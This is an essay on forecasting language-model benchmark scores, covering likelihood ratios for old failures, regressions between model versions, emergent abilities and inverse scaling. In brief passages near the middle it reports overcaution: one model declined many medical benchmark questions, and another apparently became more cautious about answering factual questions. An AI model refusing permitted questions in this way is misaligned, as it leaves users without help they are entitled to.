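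In July 2022 Steinhardt published new forecasts for the following summer, and these held up well. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, a little below Steinhardt's median, and the best MMLU score was GPT-4's 86.4%, a little above it. Hypermind's forecasters were too low on MMLU again, with a median of 72.5%. Steinhardt had said at the time that this looked too low, because Minerva was so much better than Chinchilla at the scientific subjects that a model with the strengths of both would already score about 74%. MMLU is now of little use for separating frontier models, since GPT-4's score in 2023 was already close to the 89.8% estimated for experts.

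The rules for MATH prohibited calculators and similar tools. In August 2023 GPT-4 reached 84.3% when it could write and run code, and a commenter on Steinhardt's results asked why that shouldn't count. One answer was that code makes many competition problems much easier, because a program can try a thousand possible answers. That is a fair reason to exclude the score from a contest about mathematical reasoning, but not to say that GPT-4 couldn't solve the problems.

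A larger tournament produced similar errors. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Some were experts in their fields and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened:

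| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The MMLU score reached | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four misses came from the same general progress in language models, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The forecasters also overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply cautious about technology.

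The forecasts were wrong partly because they relied on old information. In the earlier of the tournament's two rounds, the superforecasters put only a 5% chance on any model passing 55% on MATH by 2024. Minerva reached 50.3% around the time they answered. Steinhardt thinks they had missed this result, perhaps because they ran short of time. Despite their care and excellent records, they reasoned from a model that had just been surpassed.

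Across all 38 questions that had closed by 2025, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Carry-over is the same rule applied to AI models. People who use it may be following a habit that works well elsewhere, but it did very badly on MATH and MMLU.

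Experts did no better when predicting practical abilities instead of scores. In mid-2022 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do tasks such as writing a high-school history essay. Planned Obsolescence reports that the researchers expected several of these tasks to take years, and that ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do them within months. In an earlier survey, from 2016, experts had underestimated progress in language and programming but overestimated it in games and robotics.

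### The argument from flat curves

These gains don't show that every weakness goes away with the next model, and in 2020 nostalgebraist had given reasons to think that some would not. OpenAI had published graphs of how GPT-3 and its smaller versions did on each task, mostly in the few-shot setting, where the prompt contains solved examples. The average over all tasks rose steadily with size, but nostalgebraist saw that several individual curves had gone nearly flat by the full-size GPT-3, well short of what fine-tuned models achieved. These included PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, and most of the reading comprehension tasks. Other curves, such as the one for the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, were too erratic to interpret. Only some, including those for Winogrande and the passage-completion tasks, seemed to be climbing towards much better scores.

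A reader replied that a flat curve could mean either that transformers are unsuited to the task, in which case more size won't help, or that the models are still too small for it. The reader listed eight tasks, including BoolQ, where scores were flat or erratic in the smaller versions and then rose. nostalgebraist looked at the graphs again and saw only noise. The reader also complained that nostalgebraist had made no firm prediction that later evidence could disprove, and found it odd to call general improvement unsurprising while expecting particular gaps to remain.

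nostalgebraist's answer was that the doubt concerned few-shot prompting more than the models. Small transformers already knew a great deal about language, and fine-tuning was a better way to get at it. In the 2021 draft on larger language models, nostalgebraist took this further. On most tasks the few-shot GPT-3 did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model some 500 times smaller. Either GPT-3 could do far more than those scores suggested, or all that extra size had added very little. The draft also warned that a bigger model gets better at guessing what the prompt is asking for, and people then mistake this for getting better at the task.

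Scores from 2022 allow a rough check on the argument. Hoffmann and colleagues list results on several of the same tasks, though without solved examples in the prompt, so they are not the exact scores that nostalgebraist had discussed:

| Task | nostalgebraist's view in 2020 | GPT-3 | Gopher | Chinchilla | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | flat | 81.0% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 90.1% |
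| HellaSwag | climbing | 78.9% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 93.9% |
| Winogrande | climbing | 70.2% | 70.1% | 74.9% | 91.3% |
| BoolQ | too noisy | 60.5% | 79.3% | 83.7% | 91.4% |

Nostalgebraist was right about PIQA. Later models hardly improved on GPT-3's score in two years, and even Megatron-Turing, with three times as many parameters, got only 82.0%. But the curves were a poor guide to the other tasks. Scores on HellaSwag, which had looked promising, rose two points, while scores on BoolQ, where the graph had been unreadable, rose 23. The reading comprehension results also seem to go against the argument. On RACE-h, a set of English exam questions for high-school students, Chinchilla scored 82.3% and GPT-3 scored 46.8%, but the two models were tested with different prompt formats, and Hoffmann and colleagues say that the scores are not comparable.

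The warning about guessing what the prompt means applies especially to BoolQ. Without examples, a model has to work out what kind of answer the tester wants, and some of the 23-point gain may come from doing that better. If so, GPT-3 had more of the capability than its score suggested, and the gain overstates how much its successor improved on it.

In the 2021 draft, nostalgebraist expected larger models mostly to "de-noise" abilities that small ones already had, and to remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning. Minerva's MATH score is some evidence against the second prediction, although Minerva also had special training. The first is harder to test, because someone can always say that the old model had a faint version of whatever the new one does well. By the time the draft was published, nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed it.

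### Average scores and particular weaknesses

Between the summer of 2020 and the spring of 2022, the best average score on MMLU rose enough that Chinchilla must have correctly answered at least about 42% of the questions GPT-3 had missed. GPT-3's overall score was by then a badly outdated estimate of how well the best models performed, and readers could not assume, as a general rule, that an older model's failures would carry over to its successors.

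But a new model does not necessarily fix whatever the old one got wrong. Chinchilla was no better than Gopher on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and it scored 66.2% on a BIG-bench task that involved recognising dark humour, compared with Gopher's 83.1%. "Physical common sense" is also too broad a description of what stayed the same, because Chinchilla scored 79.0% on a BIG-bench task called physical intuition, up from Gopher's 59.7%. A reader could have judged physical reasoning a lasting weakness or one that was quickly disappearing, depending on which of the two benchmarks they had read about.

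How much a new model improves can depend heavily on what its developer decides to work on, as the results in science and mathematics show. Chinchilla averaged about 55% on the 19 scientific and mathematical subjects in MMLU, despite being trained on more text than GPT-3. Three months later, Minerva scored about 75% on the same subjects. Google had deliberately targeted that weakness, using mathematical text and worked solutions. An outsider could not have known from GPT-3's or Chinchilla's scores that Google was about to do this.

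## How much an old failure should change a probability

Suppose that in the spring of 2022 someone knew that GPT-3 had missed a particular exam question and wanted to guess whether Chinchilla could answer it. GPT-3's failure is some evidence that Chinchilla would fail too. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, expresses the strength of that evidence as a likelihood ratio:

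likelihood ratio = (chance that the old model fails if the successor can do the task) ÷ (chance that the old model fails if the successor can't)

To update, we multiply the odds that the successor can do the task by this ratio. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3. If the ratio is 1, the failure doesn't change the probability, and if the ratio is 0, the failure proves that the successor can't do the task.

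The calculation is simplest if successors never lose an ability. The old model then fails at everything its successor can't do, so the denominator of the likelihood ratio is 1. The numerator is the share of the successor's abilities that are new. If a third of them are new, the ratio is 1/3.

### GPT-3 and Chinchilla on MMLU

GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, and Chinchilla scored 67.6%. Corrected for guessing with (score − 25)/75, these scores mean that GPT-3 knew about 25.2% of the answers and Chinchilla knew about 56.8%. Of Chinchilla's 56.8 points, 31.6 are new, so the likelihood ratio is 31.6/56.8, or about 0.56.

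Before learning how GPT-3 did on a randomly chosen question, we would give Chinchilla a 57% chance of knowing the answer, or odds of 1.31. Multiplying by 0.56 to account for GPT-3's failure lowers the odds to 0.73, a probability of about 42%.

Counting questions gives the same result. Out of 1,000 questions, GPT-3 knows 252, and Chinchilla knows those plus another 316. Chinchilla therefore knows 316 of the 748 questions GPT-3 doesn't, or 42%. GPT-3's failure is evidence, but it lowers the probability that Chinchilla knows the answer by only about 15 percentage points, from about 57%. A success would have been much stronger evidence, because Chinchilla is assumed to know everything GPT-3 knows.

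### When the old model failed almost everything

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles from ARC Prize in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. A leading model scored 3.0% in May 2025, and another scored 84.6% in February 2026. Blind guessing almost never produces the right grid, so these scores need no correction. The chance that the newer model solves a puzzle the older one failed is

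(84.6 − 3.0) / (100 − 3.0) = 84.1%

Without knowing about the failure, we would have said 84.6%. The likelihood ratio is 0.96, so the failure tells us almost nothing.

The older model's failure on a puzzle is weak evidence about whether its successor will solve it, because the older model failed nearly every puzzle, both those its successor would solve and those it wouldn't. A failure is more informative when the old model usually succeeds. If the old model solves 80% of the tasks and its successor solves 85%, the successor solves a quarter of the tasks that the old one failed, and the likelihood ratio for a failure is about 0.06.

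People tend to be most impressed by tests on which models score close to zero. Such a score is strong evidence about the model that got it, but by this calculation it is very weak evidence about which tasks a much better successor will fail.

### Near misses and total failures

So far every failure has counted the same, but a model may nearly solve one task and get nowhere with another. Item response theory, which exam designers use to put test-takers and questions on a common scale, allows for this. In its simplest form, the chance of success is

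P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, so a gain of two units multiplies them by about 7.4. With that gain, the successor has a 28% chance of solving a task the old model solved 5% of the time, and a 76% chance of solving one the old model solved 30% of the time. For a task the old model solved once in a thousand attempts, the chance stays below 1%.

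Running each task once doesn't distinguish these cases well, because the old model fails the 5% task 95% of the time and the 30% task 70% of the time. Ten attempts work much better, since the model fails all ten about 60% of the time on the 5% task but only about 3% of the time on the 30% task. Even after ten straight failures, though, the upper limit on the success rate at 95% confidence is 26%, which a gain of two units would raise to 72%. After a hundred straight failures, the upper limit is about 3%, which the same gain would raise to only 18%.

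*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tested older and newer versions of two small open models on 2,000 questions, asked ten times each, from MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU with ten options per question. Qwen 2.5 got 953 of the questions wrong every time, and Cacioli's counts imply that its successor, Qwen 3, also got at least 680 of those (71%) wrong every time. Almost all the questions that Qwen 2.5 had answered correctly about half the time showed a reliable change.

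Total failures therefore mostly persisted, as the formula predicts for a modest gain. But results got worse on many of the middling questions, which the formula doesn't allow for. If a model has a single ability and that ability rises, the model's chance of success should go up on every question.

### How the ECI uses this model

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies a version of the same formula to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method:

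score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has one capability number, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The slope is steep if a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because a model that can do one needs little more capability to do most of the others. Ho and colleagues fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit leaves the scale arbitrary, so the index needs two fixed points. One is GPT-5 at 150, and Gringras and Salahshoor give the other as Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.

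We can use these numbers to estimate how a model would score on a benchmark it has never been run on. They don't show which of its failures were near misses, because the method uses only average scores. To identify near misses, we need the old model's results on individual tasks, preferably from several attempts at each.

Some models fit the formula poorly. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The researchers take this as weak evidence that the two developers optimised for different things.

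### The successor's average has to be a forecast

The MMLU calculation used Chinchilla's actual score, which nobody outside DeepMind had before March 2022. The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest expected the best score by June 2022 to be 57.1%. After correcting for guessing, a successor with that score would know 43% of the answers, and the chance that it knows an answer GPT-3 didn't know would be 24% instead of 42%.

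In this case, the forecasting error changes the answer more than GPT-3's failure does. The difference is even greater for ARC-AGI-2. Someone who in May 2025 expected a score of 20% the following February would have put the chance that the newer model would solve a puzzle the older one had failed at about 18%, even with a correct Bayesian update. With an accurate forecast, the same calculation would have given 84%.

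One way to forecast a successor's score is to extend a trend. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had been gaining about 0.55 units of capability a year on their scale, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67. On a benchmark with a slope of 3.6, a year at that rate would raise a score from 5% to 28%.

Extending the trend is least reliable for new, very hard benchmarks. Nearly all scores on them are close to zero, where the curve is flat, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult such benchmarks are. Overestimating the difficulty would make the forecast too low, so the old failure would look more lasting than it is.

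### Failures cluster by type

An average likelihood ratio applies to a question picked at random, but people usually want to know about a particular kind of question. The subject scores that Hoffmann and colleagues published for Gopher and Chinchilla show how much the kind of question can matter. Across all of MMLU, the no-loss calculation gives Chinchilla a 19% chance of knowing an answer that Gopher didn't.

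In international law, Gopher scored 77.7% and Chinchilla 90.9%, and the same calculation gives 59%. In high-school mathematics, Gopher did no better than guessing and Chinchilla scored 31.9%, which gives 9%. These figures are rough because each rests on few questions, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. The overall figure of 19% would have been far too low for law and too high for mathematics.

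It is better to use scores from the narrowest group of tasks that still has enough questions to give a steady average. But the successor's score on that group also has to be forecast. For example, after Minerva, the low figure for mathematics would have been out of date by the summer.

The calculation gives a negative probability for college mathematics, where Chinchilla scored below Gopher. Either the drop was due to chance or successors sometimes lose abilities.

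### Abilities that successors lose

In the best-known report of a model getting worse, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about the level of random guessing. On a task of repeatedly squaring and adding digits, it fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. GPT-3.5 improved on both tasks over the same three months.

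The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. On the prime number questions, the March version of GPT-4 wrote 638 characters per answer on average, while the June version wrote about four, only enough for "yes" or "no". The June version may still have been able to do the reasoning but no longer did it when asked in this way.

An earlier version of the study used only prime numbers, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported its result as a fall in accuracy from 97.6% to 2.4%. A critical blog post, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added 500 numbers that were not prime. It found that the March version almost always answered "prime", the June version almost always answered "not prime", and neither really checked for divisors. On that evidence, GPT-4's default answer had changed, but it had not lost any mathematical ability.

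Chen and colleagues later included non-primes too, and the drop was smaller but still large. However, they drew their non-primes at random, so more than half would have been even, while the blog post used only numbers without small factors. A model that answers "prime" unless it sees an obvious factor does well on the random set and badly on the blog post's set. GPT-4's score may have dropped because it lost this useful shortcut.

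More recent work has counted gains and losses question by question. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions, the newer versions got between 25% and 29% of their predecessors' correct answers wrong. Their counts also make it possible to work out the likelihood ratio directly, without assuming that nothing is lost:

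| Update | Newer model's score on all questions | Its score on questions the older model missed | Predicted score on missed questions if nothing were lost | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 31.1% | 12.6% | below zero | 0.32 |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | 29.3% | 13.2% | 2.5% | 0.37 |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 43.6% | 24.4% | 3.6% | 0.42 |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | 41.5% | 26.0% | 12.3% | 0.50 |
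| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 43.5% | 30.3% | 20.1% | 0.56 |

In every case, the newer model did better on the missed questions than the no-loss calculation predicts. It got some questions wrong that the older model had answered correctly, so it must have gained more on the missed questions to reach its overall score. Still, all the ratios are well below 1, so the old failures were useful evidence, especially for small model updates. Guessing gets about a tenth of these questions right, so Llama 3.1 had hardly improved on the questions Llama 3 missed.

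Some of these changes are noise, because Sheng and Lu took only one answer per question from each model. Cacioli checked this on the same pair of Llama models and found that about a quarter of the changes in single answers disappeared with ten attempts at each question. Single answers also missed 42% of the reliable changes. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, 306 questions reliably improved and 254 got worse, for an average gain of only 2.8 points. One of Cacioli's statistical checks could not distinguish the number of losses from chance, but reliable changes typically shifted the number of correct answers by nine out of ten, which is hard to explain by chance.

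Losses also depend on the kind of task. On GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems, Qwen 3 failed only 2.6% of the problems its predecessor had solved. On the much harder MATH problems, Mistral v0.3 failed 55% of those its predecessor had solved, but still scored slightly higher than its predecessor overall. In Cacioli's tests, Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and Qwen 3 at law.

To allow for losses, let o and s be the shares of tasks that the old model and its successor can do, and r the share of the old model's abilities that the successor loses. The chance that the successor can do something the old model couldn't is then

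(s − o × (1 − r)) / (1 − o)

If r is zero, the result for GPT-3 and Chinchilla is 42%, as before. If Chinchilla were unable to answer a quarter of the questions GPT-3 could answer, the result would be 51%, not far below the 57% we started with. A quarter is probably too high for such a large improvement, but nobody has published the question-by-question comparison needed to check.

There is less evidence of this kind for frontier models, but it also suggests that newer models fail some tasks that older ones solved. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) found 71 programming tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and the older Claude Sonnet 4 both solved, 62 that only Opus solved, and 37 that only Sonnet solved. Opus therefore failed about a third of the tasks that Sonnet solved, even though it belongs to a larger class of model.

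A newer model's average score is sometimes also lower than its predecessor's. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found Claude Opus 4.8 less accurate than Opus 4.7 on the same science questions, although successive GPT and Gemini models improved steadily. In *AutoLab* (2026), a benchmark of 36 long research and engineering tasks, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored lower than Qwen 3.5 Plus, while the newer models from three other developers scored higher than their predecessors.

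However, a small drop in score may mean little. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested how well models judge the quality of software requirements, using a score that penalises both false alarms and misses. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 all did worse than GPT-5, with median scores of 0.31, 0.37 and 0.30. But GPT-5.5's score had a standard deviation of almost 0.10 between runs, which is larger than any difference among those three medians.

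The cause of a loss affects whether it will last. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that GPT-4o knew fewer obscure facts than GPT-4 and attributed this to GPT-4o being a smaller model built for efficiency. A smaller model has less room to store facts, so the loss may well be real, but a larger successor could reverse it. The same study found a drop from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 and suggested that later training had made Sonnet 4 more cautious about answering. If so, Sonnet 4 may still know the facts.

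*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 declined enough questions on several medical benchmarks to lower its raw scores. On the questions it did answer, it was at least as accurate as Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. That comparison could favor Fable 5 if it tended to refuse the harder questions, so a fair test would score all three models on only the questions Fable 5 answered.

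## Why a score near zero can become a high score in one generation

A successor's score is hardest to forecast when every earlier model scored close to zero, because those scores show no trend to extend. Yet some of the largest gains have started near zero. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". As model size increases, scores stay at the level of guessing and then rise sharply.

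On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, then the score jumped at 13 billion parameters. The score of Google's LaMDA jumped in the same way at 68 billion. On MMLU, versions of GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while the full-size models scored well above chance.

Scores on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, took longer to improve. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance when the prompt contained one solved example. GPT-3's developers thought its design might be the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM kept GPT-3's general design, and its score rose well above chance between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. The prompt may have caused some of GPT-3's failure,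 though, because nostalgebraist lists Word in Context among the tasks for which GPT-3's developers used "severely suboptimal" prompts.

Wei, Tay and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such gains by extrapolating from smaller models. They also called tasks that models could not yet do "prime candidates for future emergence". If they are right, a model's score of zero on a task is little help in predicting the next model's score.

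### How all-or-nothing scoring hides progress

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mostly from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and p rises smoothly as models grow. If the answer only counts when all L tokens are right, then

chance of a fully correct answer ≈ p^L

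The same formula applies to a problem that takes several steps, all of which have to be right:

| Accuracy per step | Average steps right out of ten | All ten right | All thirty right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | almost never |
| 80% | 8 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% | 74% |

Improving per-step accuracy from 50% to 80% raises the pass rate on ten-step problems by only 11 percentage points, while going from 80% to 95% raises it by another 49. On thirty-step problems, a model that gets 80% of the steps right looks as if it can't do the task.

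The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, and Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that they aren't. If a model solves 80% of the problems perfectly and gets every step of the others wrong, its per-step accuracy and pass rate are both 80%. A model that notices and corrects its own mistakes will also do better than the formula predicts. Real scores may therefore rise earlier and less steeply than those in the table.

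To test the idea, the three researchers had four sizes of GPT-3 multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The ability seemed to appear suddenly in the largest models when they marked answers right or wrong, but the same answers showed steady improvement with model size when they counted how many tokens needed changing in each. A short test usually misses a very low success rate, so they also generated more questions, and found that even the smallest models were right more often than chance.

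In BIG-bench, two scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One gives credit only if the answer matches the correct text exactly. The other gives full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option, and no credit otherwise.

Wei, Tay and colleagues had already warned that exact matching can hide gradual gains. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that small models were getting better at predicting the correct answer while their scores stayed near chance. But they pointed out that this improvement neither explained the jump in the score nor showed at what size it would happen.

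Partial credit can also give a high score to an answer that is far off. A sum that comes out as 8,412 instead of 3,412 has only one wrong digit, but it is off by 5,000. A nearly right model is no use to someone who needs correct sums, so for them the improvement really is sudden. The pass rate is the better measure of whether the old model could do the task reliably, but per-step accuracy is usually a better guide to how close its successor is.

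### Jumps that remain under smoother measures

How a test is scored doesn't explain every jump, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same text and compared their scores with their pre-training loss. On eight of twelve tasks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which included MMLU and the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K, scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

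On MMLU, this threshold remained when Du and colleagues used a smooth measure, the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Models of different sizes but equal loss also scored about the same. A tester who knew a model's loss could therefore tell whether it was close to the threshold, but only after other models had crossed it. The threshold of 2.2 also depends on the training text and how the developer splits it into tokens.

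Chance may explain some of the other jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers of various sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training examples. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes they fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, and the groups stayed separate under a continuous measure of error.

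The share of training runs that succeeded increased gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could still see a sudden jump at the first size where the run succeeded.

Zhao and colleagues found something similar with MMLU. They made 80 copies of a Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset the last layer of each to random values, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, some copies scored near zero because they hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. All the copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher.

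An old model may therefore have failed partly because of bad luck in training, in which case a second run of the same size might have succeeded. Nobody knows how often this happens with frontier models, because training the same one many times would cost too much.

### Scores that fall and then rise

On some tasks, larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find such tasks. It drew 99 entries, and 11 won prizes. People found the winning tasks easy and agreed with the answer key at least 98% of the time.

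One winning task asks the model to repeat a sentence that contains a spelling mistake. Small models usually copy the mistake, but larger ones more often correct it, probably because they predict the correct sentence more strongly. GPT-4 also corrected a mistake it was supposed to copy. Another task adds "not" to each question, and a model that overlooks the word answers the original question.

These results did not reliably predict how a larger model would score. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports results for PaLM, which had about five times the training compute of the largest models in the contest. Scores kept falling with size on only four of the 11 tasks. On six they fell and then rose, and on one they rose throughout.

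Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that each of these tasks contains an easier, distracting task. Small models can do neither the real task nor the distracting one, so they score near chance. Medium-sized models do the distracting task, which lowers their score, and large ones ignore it. The researchers call this explanation speculative and didn't test it. They also warn that the upturn doesn't mean PaLM had solved the tasks, because on several of them the largest version still scored no higher than the smallest.

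An improving trend can also reverse. On a task that tests whether a model obeys instructions hidden in its input, results first improved with model size and then got worse.

### How well researchers can predict scores

Most forecasts are weakest at predicting a model's score from its loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell, changed direction, jumped, fluctuated widely or showed no trend. Small changes in the set-up also affected the trends. Scores on one common-sense test followed a clean trend in one study but an irregular one in another that used fewer answer options.

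Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 20% and the strongest wrong option 15%, while a larger model gives them 30% and 35%. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer, but it gets the question wrong.

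Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how closely results on individual school science questions tracked training compute. When they scored models by the log of the probability given to the correct answer, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they compared that probability only with those of the other listed options, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40%. The Brier score, a form of partial credit based on these relative probabilities, had smoothed out some of the jumps in the 2023 study but did not restore the lost predictability, so a smooth measure can still be a poor basis for a forecast.

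More recent work suggests that task scores can be predicted, at least when models share a training recipe. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple curve as training compute increases, if the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that prediction errors are larger on tasks whose scores fluctuate more near the end of training.

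van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, dealt directly with scores near zero. They showed each model part of a worked solution and varied how much it saw. Small models that failed every problem unaided began to solve some with help, and their scores rose smoothly as the hints grew. The researchers fitted a single curve to model size and amount of help, then used it to predict how larger models would do with no help.

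One test used only the two smallest Qwen 2.5 models to predict how the 32-billion-parameter version would score on AIME, a mathematics competition. Ordinary extrapolation predicted nearly 100%, but the real score was 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points. On GSM8K, ordinary extrapolation predicted a score 13 points too low, so extrapolating from near-zero scores can produce forecasts that are too high or too low.

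*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) predict a model's missing benchmark scores from its known ones, using public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks.

| Source | What the forecast uses | Typical error |
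|---|---|---|
| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | Earlier accuracy and token losses | 1.99% on average over 66 tasks, against 3.56% for a standard curve |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | Smaller models in the same family, with hints | Median of 4.3 points, against 21 without hints |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | Five known scores of a newly released model | Median of 4.83 points |

The errors aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and the methods of averaging differ. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method also requires five scores from the new model, so it can save the cost of further tests after a release but can't predict scores for a model that nobody has tested.

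Good forecasts from small models may also require several training runs. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested a version of their method that uses a stronger model's help instead of written hints. Its forecasts for one family of models had an average error of 3.3 points, which rose to 10.2 points with only one run at each level of compute. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the result of a single run can depend on luck.

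### When developers change the method

Forecasts from smaller models assume that developers will build the next model in much the same way. On MATH, where making models larger had barely helped on its own, Google changed its methods and raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3% with Minerva in June 2022. GPT-4 with the ability to run code reached 84.3% in August 2023.

Minerva's score came from several changes at once, so it doesn't show how much writing out the working contributed. An experiment by Wei, Kim and colleagues isolates that effect better. One of the contest's tasks tests a simple rule of logic: if rain always makes the street wet, and the street is dry, then it hasn't rained. Larger models had done worse on this task, and even with a solved example in the prompt, the largest PaLM was not meaningfully better than the smallest. When the researchers added the reasoning to that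 example, PaLM models of every size, from 1 billion to 540 billion parameters, got nearly every question right.

The parameters hadn't changed, so the earlier scores had greatly understated what the models could do. The gains were smaller elsewhere. On a task that gives familiar symbols a new meaning, writing out the reasoning helped only the largest PaLM model, and by about six points.

Reasoning training makes this way of working part of the model, so users no longer have to supply an example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, treats the abilities of reasoning models separately. It links them to more reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) and to searching for solutions while answering. Neither requires a larger model, so a plot of scores against model size alone can fail to show the gain at all.

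The ten-step formula shows why tools can have a large effect. Suppose three of the ten steps are calculations, and a model gets each of those right 60% of the time and each of the other seven steps right 95% of the time. It solves about 15% of the problems. With a calculator that makes the three calculations reliable, it solves about 70%, although it is no better at the other seven steps.

If a new method doesn't help an old model, that is also only weak evidence that it won't help the successor. Wei, Tay and colleagues report that prompts with step-by-step reasoning beat ordinary prompts on mathematical word problems only once LaMDA had 68 billion parameters. Instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at tasks they hadn't seen, but improved larger ones.

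Other methods help much smaller models. Fine-tuning that taught models to write down intermediate results improved eight-digit addition in models with as few as 40 million parameters. GPT-3 needed 13 billion parameters to add three-digit numbers from a few examples, though it had no special training for the task.

### What to measure in the old model

A model that fails all of 100 ten-step problems could be getting none of the steps right or, if the steps are independent, about 70% of them. The pass rate is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires marking the individual steps. If the next model makes half as many mistakes per step, a rise from 70% to 85% of steps correct will let it solve about 20% of the problems, while a rise from zero to 50% will let it solve about one in a thousand.

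A per-step score from one model doesn't show how fast models are improving. Suppose three successive models get 20%, 60% and 80% of the steps right on ten-step problems. Their mistakes have halved each time, and if this continues, the next model will get 90% of the steps right and solve about 35% of the problems. The pass rates of the three models would be roughly 0%, 0.6% and 11%, and on a test of 100 problems the second model would score zero more often than not. The next model's score would be much harder to predict from those pass rates alone.

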